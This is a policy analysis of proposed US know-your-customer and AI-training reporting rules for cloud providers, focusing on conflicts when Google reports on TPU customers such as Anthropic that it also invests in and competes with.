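# Know-your-customer rules for cloud providers that compete with their customers: Google, its TPUs and the 2024 US proposal

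## Renting AI chips and checking who rents them

Google designs its own AI chips, trains its AI models on them, and rents the same chips to other companies, some of which build competing models. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers, which rent out computing over the internet, to verify their foreign customers' identities and tell the government when one of those customers trains a large AI model. Under such a rule, a company in Google's position could have to report on its competitors to the government.

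The proposal never took effect. Public comment closed on 29 April 2024, and the latest stage listed in Digital Policy Alert's technology regulation tracker, under *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, is the processing of those comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that wrote the proposal, has since issued a separate rule, in force from 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

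The older idea is still worth examining because data centres are among the best places for a government to find out who is training powerful models. Several of the companies that own the largest data centres also train models themselves.

### What customers rent, and why

A Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a chip that Google designed for machine learning. Training a neural network consists largely of repeatedly multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers, as the software adjusts the model's internal values. A TPU does this multiplication fast, using a fixed grid of 128 by 128 arithmetic units, but is much less flexible than an ordinary processor. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Cloud TPU* recommends the chips for large models that train for weeks or months, but not for programs that branch a lot or need high-precision arithmetic. Customers can link TPUs into groups for jobs too big for one chip.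 The main alternative is the graphics processor (GPU), such as those Nvidia sells.

A Google Cloud customer reaches TPUs over the internet and runs its own software on them. This is infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) defines IaaS broadly as any product that supplies processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources on which the customer can run software that the provider has not fixed in advance. The definition includes free trials, shared machines and machines reserved for one customer. Someone who pays for a chatbot, by contrast, uses a finished model and never controls the computer it runs on. An IaaS provider knows which machines a customer has and for how long, but the customer decides what happens on them.

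Developers rent AI chips because training a large model takes so many of them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training run, the process in which a model learns from data, would need around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days to reach 10^26 arithmetic operations. That was the reporting threshold in the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI. The estimate assumes that the chips average 34 percent of their peak speed, and it comes to about 130 million chip-hours. Newer chips would reduce the number needed, but the scale would still be large. The owner must buy the chips, place them close together with very fast links between them, and find land, power and cooling. Few developers can pay for all that up front, and a cloud company can run the building more cheaply by spreading the cost over many customers.

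Most leading developers either own data centres or have a close partner that does. Heim and colleagues cite OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic's with Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud. Google needs no partner because it builds data centres for its own products.

### From bank accounts to chip-hours

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules come from banking. When a company opens an account, a US bank must confirm that the company is real and then identify its beneficial owners, because a shell company can hide who is behind it. Under the Treasury's test, which the Commerce Department copied almost word for word into its proposal, a beneficial owner is any individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. The bank must also assess the risk, examine riskier customers more closely, keep monitoring the account after it opens, and report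 suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury bureau that enforces these duties.

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed extending know-your-customer (KYC) rules to providers of "compute", or computing power. Above some threshold of use, a provider would identify the customer and its owners, ask in general terms what the computing was for, and keep records. It would report any customer that fitted a "high-risk" profile written by the government. Suggested warning signs include funding of unclear origin and a request for far more computing than the leading models of the day need. The government could also direct a provider to refuse a customer or cut one off. When BIS announced the 2024 proposal, it also compared the requirements to KYC duties in other industries.

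Their first reason was control. Once a chip has left the country, the US government can't take it back or govern what its owner does with it. A rented chip stays in the provider's building, and the provider can meter its use and end the customer's access at any moment. A government can therefore restrict the largest users and leave everyone else alone. Egan and Heim were thinking particularly of Chinese customers, and argued against a blanket ban on their cloud access, partly because it would push them towards suppliers outside American reach.

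Egan and Heim also expected the burden to be small. They suggested a threshold at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have crossed it in 2023. Banks, by contrast, have to check enormous numbers of people, and financial-crime compliance cost US institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Egan and Heim thought most customers would fall either far below the threshold or well above it. They expected the number above it to grow, because the computing used in training was doubling every six to 12 months, so they wanted the government to review the threshold regularly.

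KYC for compute is cheap because it covers only the few companies able to spend tens of millions of dollars on one model. But those companies are, almost by definition, the ones that compete with whatever the provider is building, which makes the scheme awkward for Google. A bank that files a report on a depositor, by contrast, is rarely reporting on another bank.

The third reason was that providers already have the data. They bill by the chip-hour, and a rough calculation turns a bill into a quantity of computing:

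operations ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds of use × average share of peak speed

The provider knows the chips from the customer's order and the time from the bill, so it only has to assume or measure the last term. Egan and Heim suggested alerts when a customer reached 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A provider would usually know sooner, because customers have to talk to its sales team before they can get thousands of scarce chips. None of this requires the provider to read the customer's code or data.

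The calculation gives an upper limit on what a customer could have trained, and the true figure may be much lower. Egan and Heim note that a developer's total computing use can be two to four times what the training run takes, because of the trial and error around it. A customer may also be using the chips to serve a finished model to the public rather than to train one. Customers can also stay under the threshold by splitting the work among several providers. Bank customers did the same with cash after banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, a practice known as structuring. Cloud providers could catch such splitting by sharing information, but antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other. Billing data therefore seem good enough to identify which customers to question, but they are much weaker evidence of what those customers did.

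In the banking precedent, a duty to report did little by itself, even for firms with no particular stake in the customers concerned. Egan and Heim report that regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

### Four roles for a provider, and a separate duty to report

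KYC is only part of what a government might ask of a cloud company. Heim, Egan and colleagues distinguish four roles for such a company.

As a securer, the provider protects the building and the network, and through them the customer's training data and model weights. The weights are the numbers a model has learned, and they are what a thief would most want. Providers already offer much of this protection. Heim and colleagues judge the usual protection adequate against opportunists when the customer does its part, but inadequate against well-resourced expert attackers such as state-backed hackers.

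A record keeper stores information about who rented what and when. Providers already do this too, because they need the records for billing, maintenance and fraud detection. Many also log power consumption and traffic between machines, and some log how heavily each chip is used.

Verification takes more effort. As a verifier, the provider checks that customers are who they claim to be and that their activity matches what they say they are doing. Suppose a developer says it used its chips to train several small models, which it need not report, rather than one large model, which it must. The provider can compare that statement with the pattern of use. The tools for this are promising but unproven at this scale. Researchers working with data from an MIT computing cluster built software that told ten types of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy, but under tidier conditions than those in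 a commercial data centre. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a mistake means a false report to a regulator.

Finally, an enforcer limits or ends a customer's access. It might act on information from the police or on a regulator's refusal of a licence, even if it did not find the violation itself.

Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the government as related to these roles but distinct from them. A provider can keep records for years and hand over nothing until it receives a warrant. Alternatively, the law can require it to report certain events unprompted, such as a customer undertaking a large training run, as the 2024 proposal would have done for foreign customers. The difference is considerable when a provider competes with its customers, because officials choose whom to ask about under the first arrangement, while the provider's own staff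 decide what is reportable under the second. Some of those decisions will be judgement calls, since evidence such as a chip-hour count is approximate.

### What would make a competitor neutral

A reporting agent is a private firm that the law requires to tell the government about its customers. Banks are the familiar example. Call such a firm a neutral reporting agent if it passes three tests:

1. (Use) It uses what it learns as a reporting agent for reporting and for nothing else.
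2. (Accuracy) Its reports are correct and complete, whoever the customer is.
3. (Equal treatment) The government learns about the firm's own conduct on the same terms as it learns about the customers'.

The use test applies only to information a cloud provider has because the law requires it, such as a statement of what the computing is for or an analysis of whether a workload looks like training. A firm fails the test if that information reaches the people who plan its own models or set its prices. The test doesn't cover what a provider learns in the ordinary course of renting out chips. Google would know how many TPUs a customer had ordered even without a reporting law, because it needs that number for billing.

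Accurate reporting doesn't have to be perfect, since any provider will make mistakes when it has to infer a training run from the outside. A neutral provider makes the same mistakes about rivals, partners and strangers, and resolves doubtful cases the same way for all of them. A competitor might report its rivals too eagerly, but Heim and colleagues worry about the reverse. They see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" where a provider and a developer have close financial ties, because both profit from rapid progress. A provider can be a customer's rival and its financial partner at once, so a test should look for too little reporting as well as too much.

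Ordinary KYC does least to meet the test of equal treatment, because its duties concern customers and a company that trains a model on its own chips has no customer to identify. Heim and colleagues argue that a large technology company should not escape oversight by labelling its computing "internal" or by declining to count itself as a customer. Egan and Heim, more tentatively, thought it could be desirable for such companies to monitor and record their own use. They left the details to further research and expected that the president would probably have to grant new authority to cover it. Without that authority, a provider could handle its rivals' information properly, report all their training runs correctly, and still train a larger model of its own that would not appear in any KYC report.

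## Google as supplier, investor and competitor of the companies that use its chips

Google supplies chips to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It is also one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, resells Claude to its own cloud customers, and competes with Claude through its Gemini models. Much of this is public because Anthropic had to disclose its main contracts to investors before it sold shares on the stock market in November 2026. Google's other big TPU customers have published far less.

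### Anthropic's TPU contracts

In February 2023, Anthropic named Google Cloud its preferred cloud provider, and the Financial Times reported that Google had invested about $300 million in the company. Amazon started investing in Anthropic later that year.

The agreements have since become much larger. In *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (October 2025), Anthropic announced plans to use up to one million TPUs, in an expansion worth tens of billions of dollars. It expected well over a gigawatt of capacity to come online in 2026. Data-centre companies often measure capacity in electrical power, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

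By a rough calculation, a million TPUs would reach the 2023 executive order's threshold in less than six days, even if each did only as much work as an Nvidia H100. Heim and colleagues estimate that 60,000 H100s would take 90 days. Anthropic would never use its whole fleet for one training run, since it needs many of the chips to answer customers' requests, but it could reach the threshold with a small part of the fleet.

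In April 2026 Anthropic signed another agreement, with both Google and Broadcom, the chip company that helps Google design TPUs. Anthropic (2026) said it covers multiple gigawatts of next-generation capacity, starting in 2027 and mostly in the United States. ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* put the figure at 3.5 gigawatts, citing CNBC.

Announcements like these don't specify how much a customer must buy, but Anthropic's securities filings do. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. If it spends less, it pays Google the difference. The minimum was about $114.5 billion in the version Anthropic filed a week earlier. Zinner (2026) explained in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic can leave the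 contract only if Google seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach.

Anthropic has also committed to buy more TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for this, depending on price and how much capacity arrives, and Google is only one of the suppliers. Anthropic leaves this estimate out of its table of contractual commitments, so the $121.3 billion probably understates how much it will rely on Google's chips.

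Even so, Anthropic has other large suppliers of computing. The $121.3 billion is about 14 percent of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing and infrastructure. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs as well as on TPUs, and in April 2026 it still called Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner. A report from Google alone could therefore miss much of what Anthropic trains.

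### Google's stake, and what Anthropic tells investors about it

Google owned 13.4 percent of Anthropic after the company's initial public offering. That stake was worth about $147 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Google had invested about $23 billion before the offering. It invested about $10 billion more as one of seven companies that bought shares privately alongside the offering, which closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). The other six were Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC.

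Google can profit from its shares in Anthropic, but none of them carries a vote. They are Class N shares, which Anthropic created mainly for strategic business partners. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares otherwise have the same rights as ordinary ones, and they generally become voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. The financing agreement also caps Google's ownership at 14.99 percent, although Google can waive the cap.

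Google also agreed in March 2026 to provide up to $20 billion more at Anthropic's request through December 2030. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, calculated from the final prospectus that the share purchase in November used $10 billion of that sum, leaving $10 billion. To draw the rest, Anthropic must meet revenue targets and certain conditions in its computing contracts with third parties, and Google may defer the part that depends on revenue.

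Google has paid about $33 billion for shares in Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion for computing. Both deals give Google strong reasons to want this competitor to do well. If Anthropic failed, Google would lose a very large customer and most of the value of its stake.

Google's third source of income from Claude is the fee it keeps when businesses buy Claude through their existing Google accounts. Amazon and Microsoft also sell Claude to their account holders for a fee. Sales through the three companies made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. These sales also let the cloud companies see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms.

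Anthropic tells investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts are hard to anticipate or mitigate. Lichtenberg highlights two of the risks Anthropic describes. When chips are scarce, a cloud company might give priority to itself or to another AI developer it has invested in. It might also learn things about Anthropic's operations that help it compete.

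These warnings are weak evidence that anything has gone wrong. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Zinner notes that a supplier's contractual rights don't show that it has used them to pressure Anthropic. The warnings do show that the customer regards Google's access to information as a business risk, even without a KYC rule that would give Google more of it.

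### The UK merger decision

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined in 2024 whether the partnership counted as a merger. Under British law, an arrangement well short of a takeover can count if it gives one company "material influence" over another's policy. A minority shareholding or commercial dependence can sometimes provide that influence.

On 19 November 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic, so the partnership did not qualify for investigation under the merger rules. Google's shares carried no votes, and Anthropic was free to buy computing from other companies and was already buying it from Amazon. Two months earlier the CMA had closed its inquiry into Amazon's partnership with Anthropic on the narrower ground that the deal did not meet the size tests in the law.

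The decision was made two years ago, before the million-TPU agreement, the $121.3 billion minimum and most of Google's investment. A regulator considering the same question today would have to take into account much greater commercial dependence, though the shares still have no votes. In any case, the CMA was asking about control, and a supplier with no influence over a customer's decisions can still know a lot about that customer's business and have a financial interest in it, which are what matter for a reporting agent.

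### Apple, OpenAI, Meta and the foreign developers

Apple disclosed in a 2024 technical paper, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, that it had trained a larger model, which runs on its servers, on 8,192 fourth-generation TPUs. It trained a smaller model, which runs on the phone, on 2,048 TPUs of a later type, the v5p. Apple again described training on Google's cloud TPUs in its 2025 follow-up report.

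Those clusters were small compared with the million chips in Anthropic's planned fleet, although the comparison is a little unfair because Apple counted only the chips used for single models.

In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement under which Apple would base its next generation of foundation models on Gemini and Google's cloud technology. Apple had previously been renting Google's chips to build an alternative to Google's models. The companies still compete in phones and software, but Apple is a less convincing example of a rival AI developer using TPUs than it was in 2024.

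There is less evidence about OpenAI. Reuters reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had begun renting TPUs. Within days, OpenAI said it was testing some TPUs but had no plans to use them at scale. The Information, a technology news site, had also reported, citing a Google Cloud employee, that Google was not renting OpenAI its most powerful TPUs. If that was right, Google was already treating a competitor differently from other customers in allocating chips, which is the sort of behaviour Anthropic warns its investors about.

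Meta looks like a more substantial customer. The Information reported in November 2025 that Meta was discussing renting TPUs from Google Cloud and installing them in its own data centres from 2027. In February 2026 it reported that Meta had signed a rental agreement worth billions of dollars. Meta trains its own models, so a deal of that size would make it the second major AI competitor among Google's cloud customers.

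All of these companies are American, while the 2024 proposal concerned foreign customers. Two smaller developers fit that description better. Cohere, based in Toronto, has worked with Google Cloud since 2021, and its engineers described their methods for training language models on fourth-generation TPUs in a 2022 paper. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that makes the Jamba models, said in 2024 that it had used TPUs since the fourth generation. Both sell language models to businesses, as Google does, but neither has announced a TPU contract close in size to Anthropic's.

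### Where the chips are and who runs them

Egan and Heim argued for KYC on the assumption that a rented chip stays in the provider's building. This is no longer true of all TPUs. They now reach customers in three ways, and what Google can see of the customer differs in each.

Customers can rent TPUs in Google's data centres through its ordinary cloud service. Google owns and operates the machines, and it can meter customers' use and cut off their access. Cohere, AI21 Labs and Apple have used TPUs this way.

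Google can supply TPUs to another cloud company, which installs them in a building that it owns or leases, operates them, and rents them out. The Information reported in September 2025 that Google had agreed to such an arrangement with Fluidstack, which was to host TPUs in New York. The partner deals with the customers and measures their usage. Google may still have money at stake. In Fluidstack's case, it guaranteed $3.2 billion of the company's obligations to TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that owns a data-centre site in New York State, and received warrants for about 14 percent of TeraWulf in return.

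*Chips on a site that the customer or a third party provides.* The AI developer buys or leases the machines and runs them with its own staff or a contractor. Meta's reported plan for 2027 would work like this. Of the companies known to use TPUs, Anthropic has gone furthest with this arrangement, obtaining the chips through Broadcom. Google Cloud (2026) said in announcing the April agreement that the new capacity would come partly through its cloud services and partly as Google-built TPUs supplied by Broadcom.

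In late 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that, under the earlier agreement for up to a million TPUs, Broadcom would sell about 400,000 to Anthropic in finished racks and Anthropic would rent the other 600,000 through Google Cloud. Fluidstack would set up and maintain the purchased machines on site. A company like Fluidstack can therefore be a cloud provider in one building and a maintenance contractor in another, so anyone drafting a reporting rule would have to look at who controls access to the machines in each.

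The financing also involves Broadcom, which leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary for a quarterly fee. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic can cover those fees by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of paying cash. Broadcom is therefore Anthropic's equipment supplier and may become its lender. It has also been a shareholder since November 2026.

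Investment firms may own some of the chips. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which draws on press reports from June 2026, describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion arranged by Apollo and Blackstone. A financing company set up for the deal would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for data centres in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. No one had publicly confirmed at that point that the deal had closed. If it went ahead as described, the chips' legal owner would be that company, which would have no engineers and no way to see what the chips were doing.

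Google would presumably know how many TPUs it had supplied for use outside its own data centres and roughly where they went. That would give it an upper limit on what a customer could train. It would not have the bills and usage records that make a cloud company useful to a regulator, unless its contracts gave it access. Someone else would have to do the reporting, perhaps Fluidstack or Anthropic itself.

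### How Amazon and Microsoft compare

Google is not alone in renting computers to a company it competes with. Anthropic's filings show four such suppliers.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Period | Average per year | Supplier's own models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | About $16.5 billion | Gemini |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | About $11.0 billion | Nova |
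| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | About $6.7 billion | MAI |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, with early exit | Into 2029 | About $37 billion at full delivery | Grok |

Sean's yearly averages for the three cloud companies spread each minimum evenly over its contract. The SpaceXAI figure is based on the $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic expects to pay once all the capacity has arrived, which it expected in December 2026. At that rate, SpaceXAI would receive more each year than the other three companies' minimums combined. But either company can cancel the SpaceXAI deal on 90 days' notice once the initial terms end in early 2027, whereas Anthropic is committed to Google for years.

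Amazon's position is the most like Google's, and on financial grounds alone this report could have been about Amazon instead. Amazon designs the Trainium chips it rents to Anthropic, resells Claude, and sells competing models. It owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic, slightly more than Google does. Converting all its remaining notes into shares would raise that to 23.6 percent, but a cap on its ownership prevents this for now.

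Microsoft's position is less like Google's. It has bought Anthropic shares, but its most important investment in an AI developer is in OpenAI, of which it owned about 27 percent after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. As Anthropic's cloud provider, Microsoft would be reporting on a company that competes with both OpenAI and Microsoft itself.

Google competes more directly with Anthropic than Amazon does. It sells Gemini to many of the businesses Anthropic wants as customers, and it trains Gemini on the same family of chips it supplies to Anthropic. Every TPU it rents out is one its own researchers can't use. Google also has a wider range of customers for its chips than Amazon. Anthropic and Apple have trained models on TPUs, Meta has reportedly signed up to rent them, and OpenAI has at least tested them, so a reporting duty could give Google information about several rivals at once.

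## What the 2024 proposed rule would have required

The reporting duty that BIS proposed in January 2024 grew out of a measure against hackers. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers to steal data and target critical infrastructure, then moving to new servers before investigators could catch up. Some rented through foreign resellers, which might not record their customers' identities.

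Commerce asked the public for comments in September 2021 and received 21. Many supported record-keeping across a broad range of cloud products, though some doubted that identity checks would stop skilled hackers, who could evade them. Microsoft and Google Cloud asked the department to back away from the plan, apparently in this round, because they thought their existing protections were enough, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Cloud service providers argue for 'risk-based approach' to prevent abuse*.

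In Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, President Biden also directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large AI model that could help in cyberattacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covered both orders in one proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

The proposal would have required cloud providers to identify every foreign customer and to report only the few that trained large AI models.

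### Identifying foreign customers

Section 7.302 would have required each provider to write and follow a Customer Identification Program. Before opening an account, the provider would have to collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number, and the same for any foreign beneficial owner. It would also have to log the IP addresses from which the customer managed the account, with the date and time of each visit. It would then have to check this information, using documents or other methods, until it reasonably believed it knew who the customer was. The programme would have to set out when the provider would refuse, more closely monitor or close the account of a customer it couldn't verify.

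BIS decided not to require national identity numbers because it considered them unnecessary and too burdensome to collect. Providers would have had to keep their records for two years after a customer closed or last used an account.

Each provider would also have had to certify its programme to the U.S. Department of Commerce every year. The certification would have included the number of cloud customers, the number of foreign accounts still unverified, and the tools the provider used to detect large training runs and so find the customers it was supposed to report.

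American customers could not have avoided the checks entirely, because a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking everyone. This made the cost hard to predict. BIS estimated that the proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies, and it reached the higher number by assuming that every telecommunications reseller in the country might also resell cloud computing.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group made up mostly of small and medium-sized companies, objected that BIS had allowed only 20 minutes and $39 for each identity check. It cited a survey in which banks put the cost of one review at $500 to $4,500. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) calculated that US cloud providers would spend $2.5 billion a year if they spent the same share of revenue on KYC as US banks did in 2019. Banks are an imperfect comparison because they also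 have to monitor accounts for suspicious payments. Still, $39 looks low for a check that may involve finding out who owns a foreign company.

### Reporting a large training run

If a foreign developer rented several thousand TPUs from Google, § 7.308 would have required Google to file a report once it had "knowledge" that the deal had resulted, or could result, in the training of a covered model.

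BIS took its definition of "knowledge" from 15 CFR 772.1, the definitions section of the US export control regulations. Under that definition, a company knows something if it is certain of it or aware of a high probability that it is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness when a company consciously disregards facts it has or deliberately avoids learning them, so Google couldn't have protected itself by telling its sales staff never to ask what the chips were for.

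If a provider's only evidence is a very large bill, it may honestly not know whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not specify how much the provider would have to investigate. In explaining the penalties, BIS wrote that a provider would violate the rule by failing to report a transaction that it "knows or should know" about. "Should know" could cover a provider that was merely careless, which goes further than the rule's definition of knowledge.

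The provider would have 15 calendar days from the transaction, or from learning of it, to file its first report. BIS could then ask for more information about anything that raised national security concerns, and the provider would have 15 days to answer. The provider would also have 15 days to correct a report after learning that it had been inaccurate when filed. An ordinary deal could become reportable later if the customer's plans changed or the model turned out to be more capable than expected.

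A foreign reseller would send its report to its US provider within 15 days, and the provider would forward it to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. These deadlines could conflict because the reseller's 15 days could start when it learned of the training, while the provider's 30 days would always start with the transaction. A reseller that learned of the training 40 days after the transaction could report on time, but its provider would already have missed its deadline. If a reseller broke the reporting rules and did not correct the violation, the provider would have to suspend service to it.

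Much of each report would repeat what the identity check had collected: the customer's names, addresses, payment details, contact details and IP addresses. It would also name the ultimate beneficial owner and the place from which the training request came. On the training run itself, the U.S. Department of Commerce asked for:

- an estimate of the number of operations;
- the expected start and completion dates;
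- the customer's training practices, including (in a garbled phrase) what seems to be the main type of AI chip;
- the customer's cybersecurity practices, meaning how it protects its model weights, and any security breach in the past four years that exposed the weights or source code.

A provider could estimate the number of operations from its bills, using the calculation that Egan and Heim described. It would usually have to ask the customer about past security breaches, and probably about training practices too. Whoever filed the report would have had to certify that it was "true, correct, and complete". This is a lot to ask of a company passing on a customer's answers, and a cautious provider would want evidence for them. The certification might have led providers to learn more about their customers than the report itself required.

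### Which models would count

BIS had not finished the most important definition, which would determine which AI models the rule covered. It planned to include models that met the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" or had other "technical parameters of concern". Commerce defined a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) and performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious security risk. A covered model would also have needed capabilities that could help with malicious cyber activity. BIS's examples ranged from finding software vulnerabilities to spreading misinformation.

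Read broadly, this describes many models. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), thought that any model able to write code would have the "potential capabilities" in question, and most of the latest language models could already write code. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition pointed out that even generating a list of phone numbers to dial could help an attacker.

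The proposed rule specified when a provider would have to report and what the report would contain, but not exactly which models would trigger it. BIS would have set those technical conditions later, in what it called interpretive rules, and revised them as the technology changed. The conditions might have included a threshold for the computing used in pre-training, the main first stage of training. Executive Order 14110 set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations until Commerce chose its own conditions, but BIS did not write that number into the proposed rule.

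This approach had a legal weakness. US agencies can issue an interpretive rule without public comment, but only to explain an existing obligation. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that the technical conditions would create a new obligation, because they would determine which transactions a provider had to report, so BIS would have to seek public comment first. BIS itself had described the conditions as binding, which seems to support the coalition's argument.

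Several commenters wanted a numerical threshold. The software industry association BSA (2024), whose members include Microsoft, suggested using the 10^26 operations from the executive order. It conceded that this would catch some customers who weren't training a model and miss some small but powerful models, but it preferred an objective test to guesses about what a model might do. Feldgoise and Dohmen also thought a computing threshold was imperfect but probably the best option. They warned that if BIS set it too low, officials couldn't review all the reports, and, like Egan and Heim, that developers might split the work among providers. At 10^26 operations, though, the rule would have affected very few cloud customers.

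### Penalties, inspections and exemptions

The civil penalty could reach $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A provider that failed to report a $50 million contract could owe up to $100 million, or 200 times the Bank of Boston's penalty. Someone who broke the rule wilfully could also face a criminal fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

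BIS listed failing to report and making false or misleading statements as violations. It listed no penalty for reporting a customer whose model turned out not to qualify, as long as the provider was honest and corrected the report. A provider unsure about a customer would therefore have good reason to report it.

The government's proposed inspection powers mainly covered the identity checks. Commerce could have demanded a copy of a provider's Customer Identification Program within ten days, assessed its compliance once a year or whenever the department saw fit, and requested an audit of its procedures. It could also have asked for more information about a training report, but only if the provider had reported that customer. BIS did not propose an express power to audit providers' reports against their usage records.

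If Commerce found that a foreign person or many people in a foreign country were using American cloud services for cyberattacks, it could also impose "special measures" ordering providers to refuse or restrict the accounts concerned. These orders would last up to a year unless Commerce extended them.

A provider could gain an exemption from the identity checks by running what BIS called an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program. It would list warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity, look for them, and respond when it found them. The Secretary of Commerce would consult the defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs before granting an exemption. The Secretary would also give providers credit for cooperating with law enforcement and for joining an industry consortium to improve detection, and could revoke an exemption at any time.

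Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's proposed procedure, an exemption could have freed a provider from the annual certification and compliance assessments, but not from the duty to report AI training or the penalties for failing to do so. An exempt Google would still have reported its customers' training runs, but Commerce would no longer have received a yearly description of how Google detected them. This looks like a mistake, because the largest providers were the most likely to host big training runs and the best able to afford a programme good enough to earn the exemption.

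### Objections in the public comments

BIS received nearly 500 comments (Friedman, *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*). Amazon Web Services told the Commerce Department that the proposal could drive customers to foreign providers or to less secure machines of their own (Friedman, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*, 2024). Microsoft wanted BIS to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and keep only the most useful ones (Friedman, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*, 2024).

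The closest thing to a Google position came from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2024), which cited Google Cloud's security rating as evidence of its members' expertise. CCIA argued that the rule would exceed Commerce's legal powers, because the emergency law behind it covers only transactions with a foreign element, while the identity checks would also apply to purely American ones. It wanted BIS to rely mainly on the abuse-deterrence programmes, and noted that these would not exempt providers from the AI reports.

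The trade associations' most common complaint was that identity checks wouldn't stop hackers, who can use stolen identities or break into someone else's account. A government advisory body, the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, had already concluded in September 2023 that the checks were unlikely to reduce abuse. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked the department to drop the checks or narrow them substantially.

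This objection is much weaker against the AI reports. A hacker can rent a small server with a stolen credit card in a few minutes, but someone who wants thousands of AI chips for months has to negotiate for them. A front company might still hide the real customer, but it would have to get through those negotiations and pay a very large bill.

Many of the associations asked Commerce to deal with AI separately. In a joint letter, CCIA (2024) and ten others urged it to split the rule in two and to consider limiting AI reports to customers from "countries of concern". Feldgoise and Dohmen, analysts at CSET, also wanted to separate the duties, but for different reasons. They supported the identity checks as a first step and wanted BIS to hold back the AI reports until allied governments had adopted similar rules. Otherwise, they thought, foreign developers might avoid American providers, and allies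 might resent their companies' trade secrets going to the US government.

Feldgoise and Dohmen also asked why BIS wanted to monitor training at all, since a model does harm when someone uses it. Criminals had already used Llama 2, which Meta had released for anyone to download. BIS could reply that training is easier to detect because it requires so much computing in one place. But Feldgoise and Dohmen were right that the department hadn't explained how reports on training would prevent cyberattacks.

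#### What providers can see and disclose

The objection most relevant to Google is that providers can't see what their customers are doing. SIIA said that a provider normally sees only how much computing a customer uses and on what kind of equipment, and that customers would be very reluctant to reveal more about their models. BSA added that many contracts prevent providers from looking at customers' data. These are good arguments against asking providers about training practices and past security breaches, but they are less persuasive against reporting a customer's identity and approximate computing use, which providers already need for billing.

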